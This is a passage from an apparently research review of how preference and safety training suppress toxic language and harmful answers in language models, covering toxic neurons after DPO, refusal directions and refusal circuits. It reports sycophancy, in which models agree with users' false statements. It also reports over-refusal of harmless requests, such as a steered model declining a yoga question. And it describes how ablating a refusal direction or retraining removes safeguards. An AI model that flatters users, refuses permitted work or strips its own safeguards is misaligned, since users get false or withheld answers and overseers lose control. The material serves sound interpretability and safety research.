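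Methods that train a direction to have a large effect tend to find such parts. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that, on film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a trained direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed the training objective to match the effect of the whole state. They also note that other researchers dispute whether the pathway in one of Makelov and colleagues' cases was dormant. Makelov and colleagues don't reject the method, since they found a direction in the residual stream that did represent the position of a name and confirmed it with further experiments on the circuit.

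Penalised behaviours make the problem harder because a bypassed carrier is itself a dormant pathway. A direction trained to make a model swear might reactivate the old carrier or create a route that the model never used. Ablating the same pathway in the model from before the penalty should distinguish these cases, because it would reduce swearing only if the model had used that pathway to swear.

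### Unstable scores and rival circuits

Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that a circuit's faithfulness score depends on how the researcher ablates the rest of the model. The ablation method can also determine which circuit an algorithm finds. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of models that recover formulas from data, mean patching produced empty circuits for addition and multiplication. Makou, Niu and colleagues found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) that an evaluation can inflate accuracy by up to 85 percentage points if it keeps every outgoing connection of the selected components instead of only the connections the algorithm chose.

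Changing the prompts can matter as much. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-2 circuits on variants of the IOI task. One circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and $-0.62$ on sentences with three. It barely worked on the sentences it was found on, so this is weak evidence about how well a good circuit would transfer.

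Faithfulness scores are still meaningful, but each type of ablation replaces activations in the rest of the model with different values, so the scores measure different things. For a penalised behaviour, patching in activations from a matched harmless prompt tests whether the circuit accounts for the difference between the two prompts. Zeroing everything outside the circuit tests it under much less natural conditions. If a circuit scores well under only one type of ablation, the discrepancy needs to be explained.

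A harder objection is that several circuits may explain the same behaviour equally well. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues listed every candidate explanation for some toy models and found that structurally different circuits could all satisfy the usual criteria. Makou and colleagues found something similar in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They extracted 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in the text, using words grouped by frequency. The circuits looked different, and those for rare words were larger, but they worked about as well on words from the other groups. In every model above the smallest size, connections shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance.

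If a researcher extracts one circuit from a model before training and another after, any difference between them may only reflect the algorithm's choice among equivalent connections. Repeated extractions from the same model would show how much variation to expect. The researcher should also test each circuit in the other model, since a circuit that still works there is poor evidence of a new mechanism. Makou and colleagues' tests detected a difference in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules, so the tests can distinguish real changes from noise at least in simple cases.

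### Localisation and editing

Knowing where a behaviour comes from does not always help with removing it. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits to a single fact worked even in weights where the fact was supposedly not stored. Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. These edits are mathematically close to patching one direction, so an edit can succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that had nothing to do with the original fact.

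Later results are more encouraging. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that the layers where patching had the largest effect overlapped substantially with those where steering worked best, for example layers 12 to 18 in base Llama. Sun and colleagues used their weight-patching scores to decide how to merge specialised models, and the merged models had the best average performance of those they compared. The scores may have been useful because copying weights is closer to editing than copying activations is.

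However, steering and merging are easier than removing a behaviour permanently. An edit could stop insults by blocking the carrier from an unrelated layer, which would add another bypass and leave the carrier in place. To check for this, a researcher would have to activate the carrier directly in the edited model and see whether the insults return.

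## Toxic language after preference training

Researchers have traced which parts of a model produce toxic language, and what training changes, more closely than for any other penalised behaviour. Toxic language suits this work because a few words often make the difference between a toxic sentence and a civil one, and a neuron's value vector shows fairly directly whether the neuron promotes those words. In the first detailed study, published in January 2024, Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO leaves the machinery for toxic language in place and bypasses it. Yang and colleagues, including Lee, later found that this bypassing explains only a small part of what DPO does.

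### Finding the toxic neurons

Lee and colleagues worked with GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 MLP neurons each. They first built a linear probe using 561,808 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. The probe's input was the last layer's residual stream, averaged over all the tokens in a comment, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. Lee and colleagues then compared the probe's direction with the value vector of every MLP neuron and kept the 128 closest matches. One of the closest, in layer 19, promotes obscenities, and another, in layer 12, promotes words such as "delusional" and "arrogant".

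To check that these vectors affect the model's output, they had it continue 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out extremely toxic text, and scored the continuations with Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector. The average score was 0.453. It fell to 0.305 when they subtracted the layer-19 neuron's value vector from the residual stream at the last layer, and to 0.245 when they subtracted the probe's direction instead. But these subtractions steer the model without ablating any component, so they would make obscenities less likely whichever components were producing them.

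Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *GloSS over Toxicity*, tested the toxic neurons directly in the same model. Multiplying the neurons' activations by ten raised toxicity quickly. Suppressing those activations lowered it by less than 0.08, and suppressing more neurons sometimes raised it again. The toxic neurons can therefore produce toxic text when strongly activated, but the model can also produce it largely without them, so other components must also contribute.

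### The learned offset

Lee and colleagues generated 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences for DPO. The preferred continuation was what GPT-2 wrote when it always chose the most likely token. For the rejected one, they used the toxicity probe to push the model's activations in a toxic direction as it wrote. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs, and the toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The model's perplexity on ordinary text, which is higher when predictions are worse, rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

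Toxic words were still among GPT-2's likely outputs after preference training. Before this training, its most likely next word after "You are such a piece of" was an obscenity. Afterwards, the obscenity ranked third, behind "work" and "art".

Preference training hardly changed the weights. Every parameter vector, including the keys and values of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity of more than 0.99 with its old version. Yet those neurons were less active on the toxic prompts, so their input must have changed. Lee and colleagues subtracted the old residual stream from the new one just before the MLP in layer 19 and found that the shift was similar across prompts. They call this shift a learned *offset*, and it moves the stream out of the region where the toxic neurons fire.

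There is a mathematical reason to expect something like this. *MetaSteer* (2026) points out that the gap in log-probability between two candidate next tokens is the dot product of the final stream with the difference between their output vectors. For a given pair of tokens, that difference is fixed, so widening the gap always means pushing the stream in the same direction. To a first approximation, DPO therefore adds a fixed direction to the stream. However, the formula is exact only where the two continuations first diverge, and the training data contain many different token pairs, so the argument makes an offset plausible but doesn't prove that DPO must learn one.

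The source of the offset was a surprise. Most value vectors in the layers just before layer 19 had moved in the *opposite* direction to it. Lee and colleagues explain this by GPT-2's activation function, GeLU:

$$\mathrm{GeLU}(z)=z\,\Phi(z),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For large positive $z$ this is close to $z$, but for moderately negative $z$ it is slightly below zero. For example, $\mathrm{GeLU}(-1)=-0.16$. An inactive neuron therefore still adds its value vector to the stream, multiplied by a small negative number. If training changes that value vector, the change reaches the stream with its sign reversed.

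Suppose a toxic neuron has a key vector $k$ of length one, and on a rude prompt $k\cdot h=1.5$, so its coefficient is $\mathrm{GeLU}(1.5)=1.40$. In earlier layers, 20,000 neurons are inactive on this prompt, each with a coefficient of $-0.1$. DPO adds $0.001k$ to each of their value vectors. If those vectors have length one and are perpendicular to $k$, each still has a cosine of 0.9999995 with its old version. But together they change the stream by

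$$20{,}000\times(-0.1)\times 0.001\,k=-2k.$$

The toxic neuron's match falls from 1.5 to $-0.5$ and its coefficient from 1.40 to $-0.15$. It now slightly suppresses the words it used to promote, although its own weights have not changed.

This works only if few of the earlier neurons are active. A neuron with a coefficient of 2 would add $0.002k$, enough to cancel the effect of 20 inactive ones. If 1,000 of the 20,000 were active at that level, they would contribute $2.0k$ against $-1.9k$ from the others, and the offset would disappear. Yang and colleagues found that 87% of neurons in GPT-2 medium have a negative activation on average, so the explanation is plausible there. The figure is about 50% in the three newer models they studied. DPO could still produce an offset in those models, but the direction it moves each value vector would have to depend on the usual sign of that neuron's activation.

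Finally, Lee and colleagues reversed the training's effect on toxicity by multiplying the key vectors of the seven neurons closest to the probe by ten. The toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above its level before the training, and perplexity stayed the same.

They describe this as enlarging the region where the neurons fire. But ignoring constant terms, multiplying a key by ten can't change whether $k\cdot h$ is positive, so it only makes the neuron fire more strongly where it was already firing. The result therefore suggests that some of the seven neurons were still weakly active after DPO, which is closer to damping than to switching off.

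Amplifying the toxic neurons after DPO still raises toxicity, so DPO did not erase them. The result is much weaker evidence that DPO reduced toxicity by suppressing these neurons, because Duan and colleagues found that amplifying them also raises toxicity in the original model, where DPO has suppressed nothing.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang and colleagues measured how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity comes from quietening the toxic neurons. They trained GPT-2 medium and three newer models with DPO on the same kind of pairs. In each original model, they then set the activations of the 256 neurons closest to the toxicity probe to their average values in the DPO-trained version. If DPO works by quietening these neurons, this patch should lower toxicity about as much as DPO does.

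Each percentage in the table is the drop in toxicity from the patch divided by the drop from DPO. The last column is for a much larger patch, which covers four groups of neurons.

| Model | Original score | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 (24%) | 0.139 (121%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 (3%) | 0.278 (85%) |
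| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 (2.5%) | 0.260 (94%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 (16%) | 0.138 (117%) |

These scores come from a different detector, Detoxify, which is why GPT-2 starts at 0.545 here and at 0.453 in the earlier study. Only comparisons within a study are meaningful. (Yang and colleagues also give Mistral's score after DPO as 0.221 in an appendix, which would raise its percentages somewhat.)

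The meaning of the result depends on how the patch used average activations. A neuron might fire strongly just before an obscenity and hardly at all otherwise, so its average activation would be low both before and after DPO. If the patch fixed the neuron at its average, it would remove those bursts and, if anything, exaggerate the neuron's importance. But the four-group patch covers about half of all the neurons, and fixing that many at constant values should ruin a language model, yet perplexity barely changed. The patch may instead have added the average change to each neuron's usual activation, which would preserve the bursts and make the percentages for the toxic neurons too low.

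The small contribution seems real for GPT-2. The patch lowered toxicity by 0.080, and Duan and colleagues, using the same detector, lowered it by slightly less through direct suppression. No such check exists for the other three models.

### The four groups

To find out what else DPO changed, Yang and colleagues calculated how much less each neuron writes along the toxic direction after training:

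$$\Delta_i=(m_i^{\text{before}}v_i^{\text{before}}-m_i^{\text{after}}v_i^{\text{after}})\cdot w,$$

where $w$ is the probe's direction scaled to length one. Between 52% and 58% of neurons had a positive $\Delta_i$, which means that they contributed less toxicity after DPO. The others contributed more.

Yang and colleagues divided the neurons with a positive $\Delta_i$ into four groups, by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation before DPO was positive or negative. The last two columns give each group's share of the 239,460 such neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and the 57,501 in GPT-2 medium.

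| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Effect of DPO | Llama | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Promotes toxic words less | 25.4% | 6.9% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Opposes toxic words more | 24.4% | 39.1% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Opposes toxic words more | 24.6% | 3.2% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Promotes toxic words less | 25.5% | 50.9% |

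The first group contains the toxic neurons that Lee and colleagues meant. The last group also promotes toxic words, because its negative activations reverse value vectors that point away from toxicity. In GPT-2, patching the first group lowered the score from 0.545 to 0.407, and patching the last group as well lowered it to 0.216, almost the same score as DPO produced. In Llama, patching both groups lowered the score only from 0.496 to 0.465, and most of the total drop came from other neurons, which opposed toxic words more strongly after training.

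The four groups are a useful way to describe the change, but they are less of a discovery than they seem, partly because two yes-or-no properties always produce four groups. Because the value vectors hardly change, $\Delta_i$ is approximately $(m_i^{\text{before}}-m_i^{\text{after}})(v_i\cdot w)$. A neuron that points towards toxicity can therefore have a positive $\Delta_i$ only if its activation fell, and one that points away only if its activation rose. Yang and colleagues report this pattern, but it follows from how they selected the neurons. Across all neurons, the correlation between a neuron's alignment with the probe and its change in activation was 0.004 or less.

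A patch can reduce toxicity more than DPO does because it copies the changes that reduce toxicity and omits those that increase it. When Yang and colleagues patched only the omitted neurons, GPT-2's toxicity score rose to 0.853 and Llama's to 0.536. DPO's net effect therefore comes from changes across the whole network, where those that reduce toxicity modestly outweigh those that increase it.

Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of neurons by 1% each, always in the direction that the probe associated with less toxicity, without using anything from the DPO-trained model. Llama's toxicity score fell to 0.241, the same as after DPO, although its continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped less with the real text. This supports the idea that many tiny shifts can add up if they all point the right way, as in the example of the 20,000 neurons. It is weaker evidence about DPO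 itself, whose shifts were much less consistent in direction.

All of this depends on a single probe at the last layer. When Yang and colleagues described toxicity in GPT-2 by three directions instead of one, about 75% of value vectors pointed towards toxicity on at least one direction and away from it on another, so they no longer fit the groups. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) trained a separate toxicity probe at each of many layers in Llama-3.1-8B, and the directions from most pairs of layers had a cosine below 0.5. A probe at the last layer can still measure what each neuron adds directly to the final stream, but it will miss an early neuron that leads to toxic text by activating later ones.

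### Carrying a behaviour and accounting for its suppression

The two studies agree on more than the criticism suggests. Both found that preference training barely changes the weights, that the changes are spread through the network, and that the model can still produce toxic text. They disagree about why its output becomes less toxic. An example with invented numbers shows that this question is separate from where in the network the model writes toxicity.

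Let $L$ again be the logit of an insult minus that of a polite word. Suppose that before DPO, a toxic neuron contributes 1 to $L$ and the rest of the model contributes 2, so $L=3$. After DPO, the neuron contributes 0 and the rest of the model contributes $-1$, so $L=-1$. Silencing the neuron accounts for 1 point of the 4-point fall in $L$, or 25%. Yet driving the neuron at four times its original strength would bring $L$ back to 3.

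The recovery shows that the neuron has a strong effect on insults, while the 25% shows that DPO reduced them mostly by other means. An experimenter who saw only one of these results could misjudge either the neuron's role or how DPO worked. The same reasoning explains why, in GPT-2, amplifying seven neurons restores all of the toxicity even though quietening 256 neurons accounts for only about 24% of the reduction.

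The rest of the reduction may not involve the toxic neurons. The offset that moves the stream away from their keys can also make toxic words less likely directly, since every later layer and the final comparison with the output vectors use the same stream. Neurons that counteract toxic words more strongly after DPO have a similar effect. "Bypassed" therefore describes the change to the toxic neurons but only partly explains the reduction in toxic language.

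A third question is where training changed the weights. In the offset example, the carrier is a neuron in one layer, but the changes that silence it are in 20,000 value vectors in earlier layers.

A study of safety training supports keeping these questions apart. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to three models with about 7 billion parameters, using general harmlessness data rather than data on toxic words. They ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, not by what they write. Then, at every token, they copied the activations of the top 20,000 neurons (3–6% of the total) from each DPO-trained model into its pre-DPO version.

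By their scores, this recovered 81–102% of the improvement in safety on one benchmark and 71–82% on another, while doing the same with as many random neurons had no effect. The tokens the top neurons promote had no obvious connection with safety. Much of the suppression can therefore come from a fairly small set of neurons, but searching for neurons that promote harmful words would probably miss them.

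These results are not directly comparable with the broad shifts that Yang and colleagues reported, because Chen and colleagues used a training method that could only rescale MLP activations. This restriction may have concentrated the change in the MLPs.

### How far the conclusion extends

For toxic words in GPT-2 medium, there is strong evidence that DPO did not remove the toxic neurons. Their weights are still there, and the neurons still work. But the training was unlikely to change the weights much. At four pairs per update, 6,000 pairs make about 1,500 updates, and the learning rate was one millionth. The preferred continuations were also what the model would have written anyway, so it had nothing new to learn from them.

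Lee and colleagues suggest that the changes were small because DPO penalises the model for moving away from its old probabilities. They also suggest that finetuning without such a penalty might explain why Jain and colleagues found localised "wrappers" instead. A low learning rate and a short run could also have kept the changes small. Yang and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher and still found cosines of about 0.99, which makes this explanation less likely, but neither study varied the penalty to test its effect.

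The synthetic data introduce another bias. Lee and colleagues used the same probe to generate the toxic continuations and to choose which neurons to call toxic. DPO therefore trained the model against the same direction that defined the neurons, which should make those neurons look more important than they would after training on insults written by people. Even with this bias in their favour, they explain little of the reduction in toxicity.

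Studies of other models and training methods have had mixed results. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, applied DPO to Gemma-3-1B with pairs that a toxicity classifier had ranked. The share of toxic answers fell from 23% to 11%. New probes trained on the resulting model detected toxic answers with an AUC of 0.770, compared with 0.926 when a probe had ranked the pairs.

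The lower figure is more likely due to a shortage of examples than to ordinary DPO damaging the representation of toxicity. The new probes were trained on 500 answers each, of which perhaps 55 were toxic. Probes trained before DPO had an AUC of 0.866 on the same model, and they could not have done so well if the information had gone. Wehner and Fritz also ran each condition only once and describe their results as noisy.

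Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared six preference-training methods on three models with 3–4 billion parameters. They measured how well a linear probe could separate preferred answers from rejected ones. KTO made the answers easier to separate, while DPO made them harder to separate in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and two other methods had little effect. The effects varied between models, so a result for DPO on GPT-2 may not hold for another method or model.

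The study does not test the offset, because it concerned general preferences and involved no ablation or patching. Sinha and colleagues also trained only additions to the attention weights, so the MLP value vectors could not have changed as they did in GPT-2. If DPO produces an offset in such a model, the attention heads must create it.

The closest study of another behaviour is *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026), which examines sycophancy, meaning here agreement with a user's false statement. DPO reduced sycophancy from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. Sycophancy probes detected false statements about as well as before, and a control run of DPO on neutral pairs made no difference either. Pandey concludes that training masks the circuit without removing it.

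But the circuit that survived consists of attention heads that detect when a statement is wrong, and these heads help to restrain sycophancy. In Gemma-2-2B, silencing them raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual questions stayed at about 70%. One would therefore expect a penalty on sycophancy to preserve them. Their survival is little evidence of whether the components that produce agreement survived too.

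Pandey also compared Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base weights and newer post-training. Sycophancy fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one. Removing the sycophancy direction raised it by 10.5 percentage points in the older model and 27 points in the newer one. Pandey takes the larger increase as a sign that the circuit has become easier to reach. But the newer model ended at about 30% and the older one at about 50%, so removing the direction did not fully undo the effect of the newer training.

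If toxicity is as widely distributed as these studies suggest, removing it will require more than deleting a few neurons. Duan and colleagues collect toxic directions from all layers, combine them into one small subspace, and edit the weights directly to project that subspace out of every MLP value vector. This reduced toxicity more than DPO did.

Atil and colleagues instead train the model until its activations on toxic text are perpendicular to a toxicity direction at each of nine layers. This lowered toxicity by 6–24%. Their loss constrains the activations but not the value vectors, so the model could satisfy it by learning another offset. Amplifying the old toxic neurons after this training, as Lee and colleagues did after DPO, would show whether the model had learned one.

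## Refusals and withheld answers

Toxic language has a recognisable vocabulary, so researchers could look for the neurons that promote it. Harmful answers have much less in common. The components that recall which chemicals react may have nothing to do with those that draft a fake invoice, and the model needs both for harmless requests too. Harmful requests do have the refusal in common, so in most studies researchers look for the detector and the gate. They learn about the carrier indirectly, from whether an answer appears once the refusal stops.

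### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in the residual stream controls refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They did this at every layer and at each token that the chat format adds after the user's message, then kept the candidate direction that worked best on separate validation prompts.

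When they removed this direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer, and many of their answers were unsafe. When they added it, models refused harmless requests as well. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses could be dangerous. Removal hardly changed most scores on tests of general ability, so the drop in refusals did not come from overall damage to the models. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods, where scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Its questions about misinformation and conspiracies are close to topics that models refuse.

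After the removal, the models wrote harmful text without any training on harmful examples, so safety training had blocked that ability rather than erased it. However, an automated classifier judged only whether the text was unsafe, not whether it was accurate. This makes the result better evidence that the models can write harmful text in general than that they kept any particular dangerous knowledge.

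Arditi and colleagues selected the direction for its success in these tests, and they describe the result as an existence proof. Other directions might also work. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "cones" of up to five dimensions, in which any non-negative combination of several perpendicular directions controls refusal. The researchers found these cones by optimisation, so the cones are subject to Makelov and colleagues' warning that a direction trained to have an effect may act through a pathway the model does not normally use.

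### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Arditi and colleagues left open what their direction represents. It could represent refusal, harm or a mixture of the two, because the harmful prompts in their comparison were also prompts that the models refuse.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used models' mistakes to distinguish how they represent harmfulness from how they represent refusal. They collected harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, and checked whether the activations they produced were closer to those of refused harmful requests or accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, but at the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat format's own tokens, they grouped by whether the model would refuse.

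Zhao and colleagues report that the difference-in-means directions from the two positions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, so refusal alone cannot distinguish them. The researchers therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so that a model that recognises harm has to answer with a word of agreement.

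| Request in question | No steering | Changing the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Making a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The harmfulness direction changes the answer to match a changed judgement. The refusal direction produces "No" both times, as expected if it promotes words of refusal regardless of the question. The cake example alone would be weak evidence that the model's judgement stayed the same, because the model would answer "No" whether it judged correctly or was only pushed towards "No".

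In the terms used here, the harmfulness direction belongs to the detector, and the refusal direction belongs to a later stage, either the gate or the components that deliver the refusal. Zhao and colleagues also found that finetuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its representation of harmfulness. If harmful answers return quickly after retraining, it may therefore be only because the gate has opened. Some jailbreak prompts likewise reduce the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal high. *HARC* (2026) also reports two separable directions, and introduces a finetuning method that couples them so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusal.

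The harmfulness and refusal signals may be less separated by position than this suggests. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) patched hidden states one at a time and recorded which ones triggered a refusal. The word "bomb" had a strong effect from the early layers onwards, but the largest effects came in intermediate layers, at the tokens immediately after the harmful phrase, such as the question mark. The researchers conclude that refusal begins there. But in a short question, the question mark is also the last token of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues read harmfulness. Since adding harmfulness also causes refusal, a patch that triggers refusal could be transferring either signal. Asking the patched model whether the request is harmful would help to show which signal was transferred.

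Safety refusals can also be compared with refusals that have nothing to do with harm. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this with 213 sets of four similar prompts. In one set, two prompts ask for a phone number that a model might decline to find, one because the person doesn't exist and the other because the person is real but the number is private. The other two prompts are versions that the model should answer. Subtracting the activations for each answerable version from those for its refused counterpart gives one direction for "don't know" refusals and another for safety refusals. Across six models, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

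Much of what distinguishes a refused prompt is therefore common to both kinds of refusal and cannot simply be harm. (Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 on their shared part. This is the same finding in another form, because two vectors of length one with cosine $c$ always have a projection of $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ on the line midway between them.)

A probe trained on safety refusals identified "don't know" refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but a probe trained on "don't know" refusals identified safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, not far above chance. The "don't know" prompts often contain invented names, so a probe trained on them may have learned to recognise unfamiliar names instead of refusals.

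### Safety neurons and feature circuits

In 2026, several groups tried to find the individual parts behind refusal. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, rank neurons by their effect on the first word of a reply. Their measure is the average logit of openings such as "Sorry" minus that of openings such as "Sure". Let $d$ be the corresponding difference between output vectors. They run the model on a harmful prompt and on a slightly altered version that it recognises less easily, and give neuron $n$ the score

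$$I_n=(d\cdot v_n)\,\Delta m_n,$$

where $v_n$ is the neuron's value vector and $\Delta m_n$ the change in its coefficient. A neuron scores highly only if it both responds to the change in the prompt and writes towards one kind of opening or the other.

In Qwen3-4B, the top 50 of 350,208 neurons were all in layers 29 to 35 of 36, and they had a strong causal effect on how a reply begins. Ablating them reduced the gap between the two kinds of opening by 64%, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. Copying their activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones made the model refuse all six harmless prompts tested.

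The ablated components do not keep the model from producing harmful content. Ablation changed the form of the response to 80% of 520 harmful requests. In 296 cases, the standard refusal became a warning, for instance that the act was illegal and unethical. Another 96 responses became hedged or unclear. Only three contained harmful content, and each came with a disclaimer.

This result fits the way the researchers chose the neurons. Ranking neurons by their effect on an opening word should find the components that produce the wording of a refusal, but it could miss those that determine whether the model refuses. In a smaller test of the same ablation, Liu, Li and Wu count 12 of 14 refused prompts as switching to compliance, which is hard to reconcile with three in 520 in the larger test. The smaller test stopped after 60 tokens, so it may have overstated the effect by counting replies as compliant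 just because they no longer opened with a refusal.

They attribute the surviving warnings to pretraining because ablating 500 neurons did not remove them. But this shows only that the warnings did not need those neurons. A comparison with the base model would be better evidence of where the warnings came from. The 50-neuron result also depends on the model. In a comparison across models, ablating the top-ranked neurons reduced the gap by 61% in Qwen3-4B, by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and not at all in another Gemma model.

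Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, used transcoders to split MLP activations into features. They scored each feature by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the refusal's log-probability, then kept the features that scored highly on three different sets of harmful prompts. This left 1.2–1.8% of the features. On 520 new harmful requests, setting these features to zero reduced refusals in a small Llama 3.2 model from 96.2% to 48.7%. Amplifying them tenfold raised refusals to 99.4%.

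The circuit clearly affects refusal, but half of the refusals survived without it. The circuit is also a much larger share of its model than the 50 neurons in Qwen, which are 0.014% of the total. As a control, the researchers scaled the same number of random features, and the refusal rate stayed within about 8% of its average. But most transcoder features are inactive on any given prompt, so scaling random ones often changes nothing. Scaling features that are equally active on harmful prompts but unrelated to refusal would be a harder test. Refusals can also fall without an equal rise in harmful answers, as the warnings from Qwen show.

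Liu, Fu and Ho also tested the circuit by training models to reason better, with no safety objective. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell by about 25 percentage points over 500 steps, but it stayed above 95% when they penalised changes in the circuit's activations. This supports the claim that the features matter for refusal, although a strong penalty also made one model refuse more harmless requests.

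### Why a direction can matter when few neurons do

Suppose that a model refuses when the residual stream's component along a direction $r$ is above 4. On a harmful prompt, 1,000 neurons each add 0.01 to that component, bringing it to 10. Ablating any 50 of them leaves 9.5, so the model still refuses. An experimenter would have to ablate 600 to bring the component down to 4 and stop the refusal. Removing the direction from the stream takes the component to zero, because it removes every neuron's contribution at once.

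Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, measured which attention and MLP blocks contribute to the refusal direction in four models. They searched for a small set of blocks where removing the direction from each block's output would have the same effect as removing it from the residual stream. Between 28% and 48% of the earlier blocks were enough to reproduce 88–101% of the effect. Attention blocks supplied most of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, while some MLP blocks worked against refusal.

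Siu and colleagues call this mechanism sparse, which is fair if we count blocks but not if we count neurons. In Qwen3-4B the set has 11 blocks, seven of which are MLP layers with nearly 10,000 neurons each. Removing the direction from just the blocks outside the set produced 35% of the full effect in that model, though only 2–3% in Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4-mini.

The 11 blocks in Qwen3-4B are all in layers 6 to 18, well before the 50 neurons that Liu, Li and Wu found in layers 29 to 35. This suggests that many components build the refusal signal in the middle of the network, and a few late neurons turn it into a stock phrase. Ablating the late neurons changes the phrase but leaves the signal, which can still affect the reply in other ways.

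A second claim by Siu and colleagues is less convincing. They found that about half of the stream's dimensions account for 95% of the refusal direction's squared length, and that steering with only those dimensions works nearly as well as steering with all of them. But in a direction whose entries are drawn at random from a normal distribution, the largest 55% of entries would also account for 95%, so the refusal direction is hardly sparser than a random one. Their control, a randomly rotated refusal direction, failed to steer the model, but it would probably fail even with all its dimensions because it is a different direction.

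Directions that look quite different can also have the same effect. Cheng and colleagues, whose work on steering and patching appears above, compared refusal vectors obtained from a difference in means, from training on example responses, and from training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the circuits they acted through shared about 90% of their connections. A circuit found with one vector recovered most of the effect of another, while random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10%.

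Vectors with a low cosine can still have the same effect. For example, $(1,3,0)$ and $(1,0,3)$ have a cosine of 0.1, but their effects are identical if later components read only the first number. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues kept most of each vector's effect after setting 85–96% of its entries to zero, and the methods agreed on some of the entries that mattered. Comparing these circuits with those for an unrelated vector added at the same layer would show how much of the 90% overlap is specific to refusal.

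### Refusal under different training methods

The circuit may also depend on how developers taught the model to refuse. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, started from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and trained each in three ways. One was ordinary supervised finetuning. Another added written reasoning about why a request was safe or harmful. The third was ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), which uses preferred and rejected answers. The researchers then used patching to rank attention heads and MLP layers by their effect on refusal. These are the results for Llama:

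| Training | Harmful answers on StrongREJECT | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Main components found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% | 6.0% | Not compared |
| Supervised finetuning | 34.3% | 59.6% | An attention head that opposes refusal |
| Finetuning with reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% | An MLP layer near the output that promotes refusal |
| ORPO | 1.2% | 34.4% | Weaker effects spread over MLP layers |

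StrongREJECT contains harmful requests, some of them disguised, and XSTest contains harmless requests that look harmful. The finetuned Llama refused more than half of the harmless requests and answered a third of the harmful ones, so its gate distinguished poorly between them.

The other models did not show the same pattern of components. In Qwen, MLP layers dominated after all three kinds of training. In all three models, however, the refusal directions from supervised finetuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the first two directions also peaked in particular layers, whereas the third grew gradually through the network.

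Nguyen and colleagues conclude that written reasoning produces a different kind of refusal, but there may be a simpler explanation. In a model trained to reason first, the refusal may not be determined until the model has written some of its reasoning. Activations from the end of the prompt would then contain only an early stage of the process, and the refusal direction should look weaker and different there even if the mechanism that finally triggers refusal were the same. Extracting the direction again at the end of the reasoning would test this.

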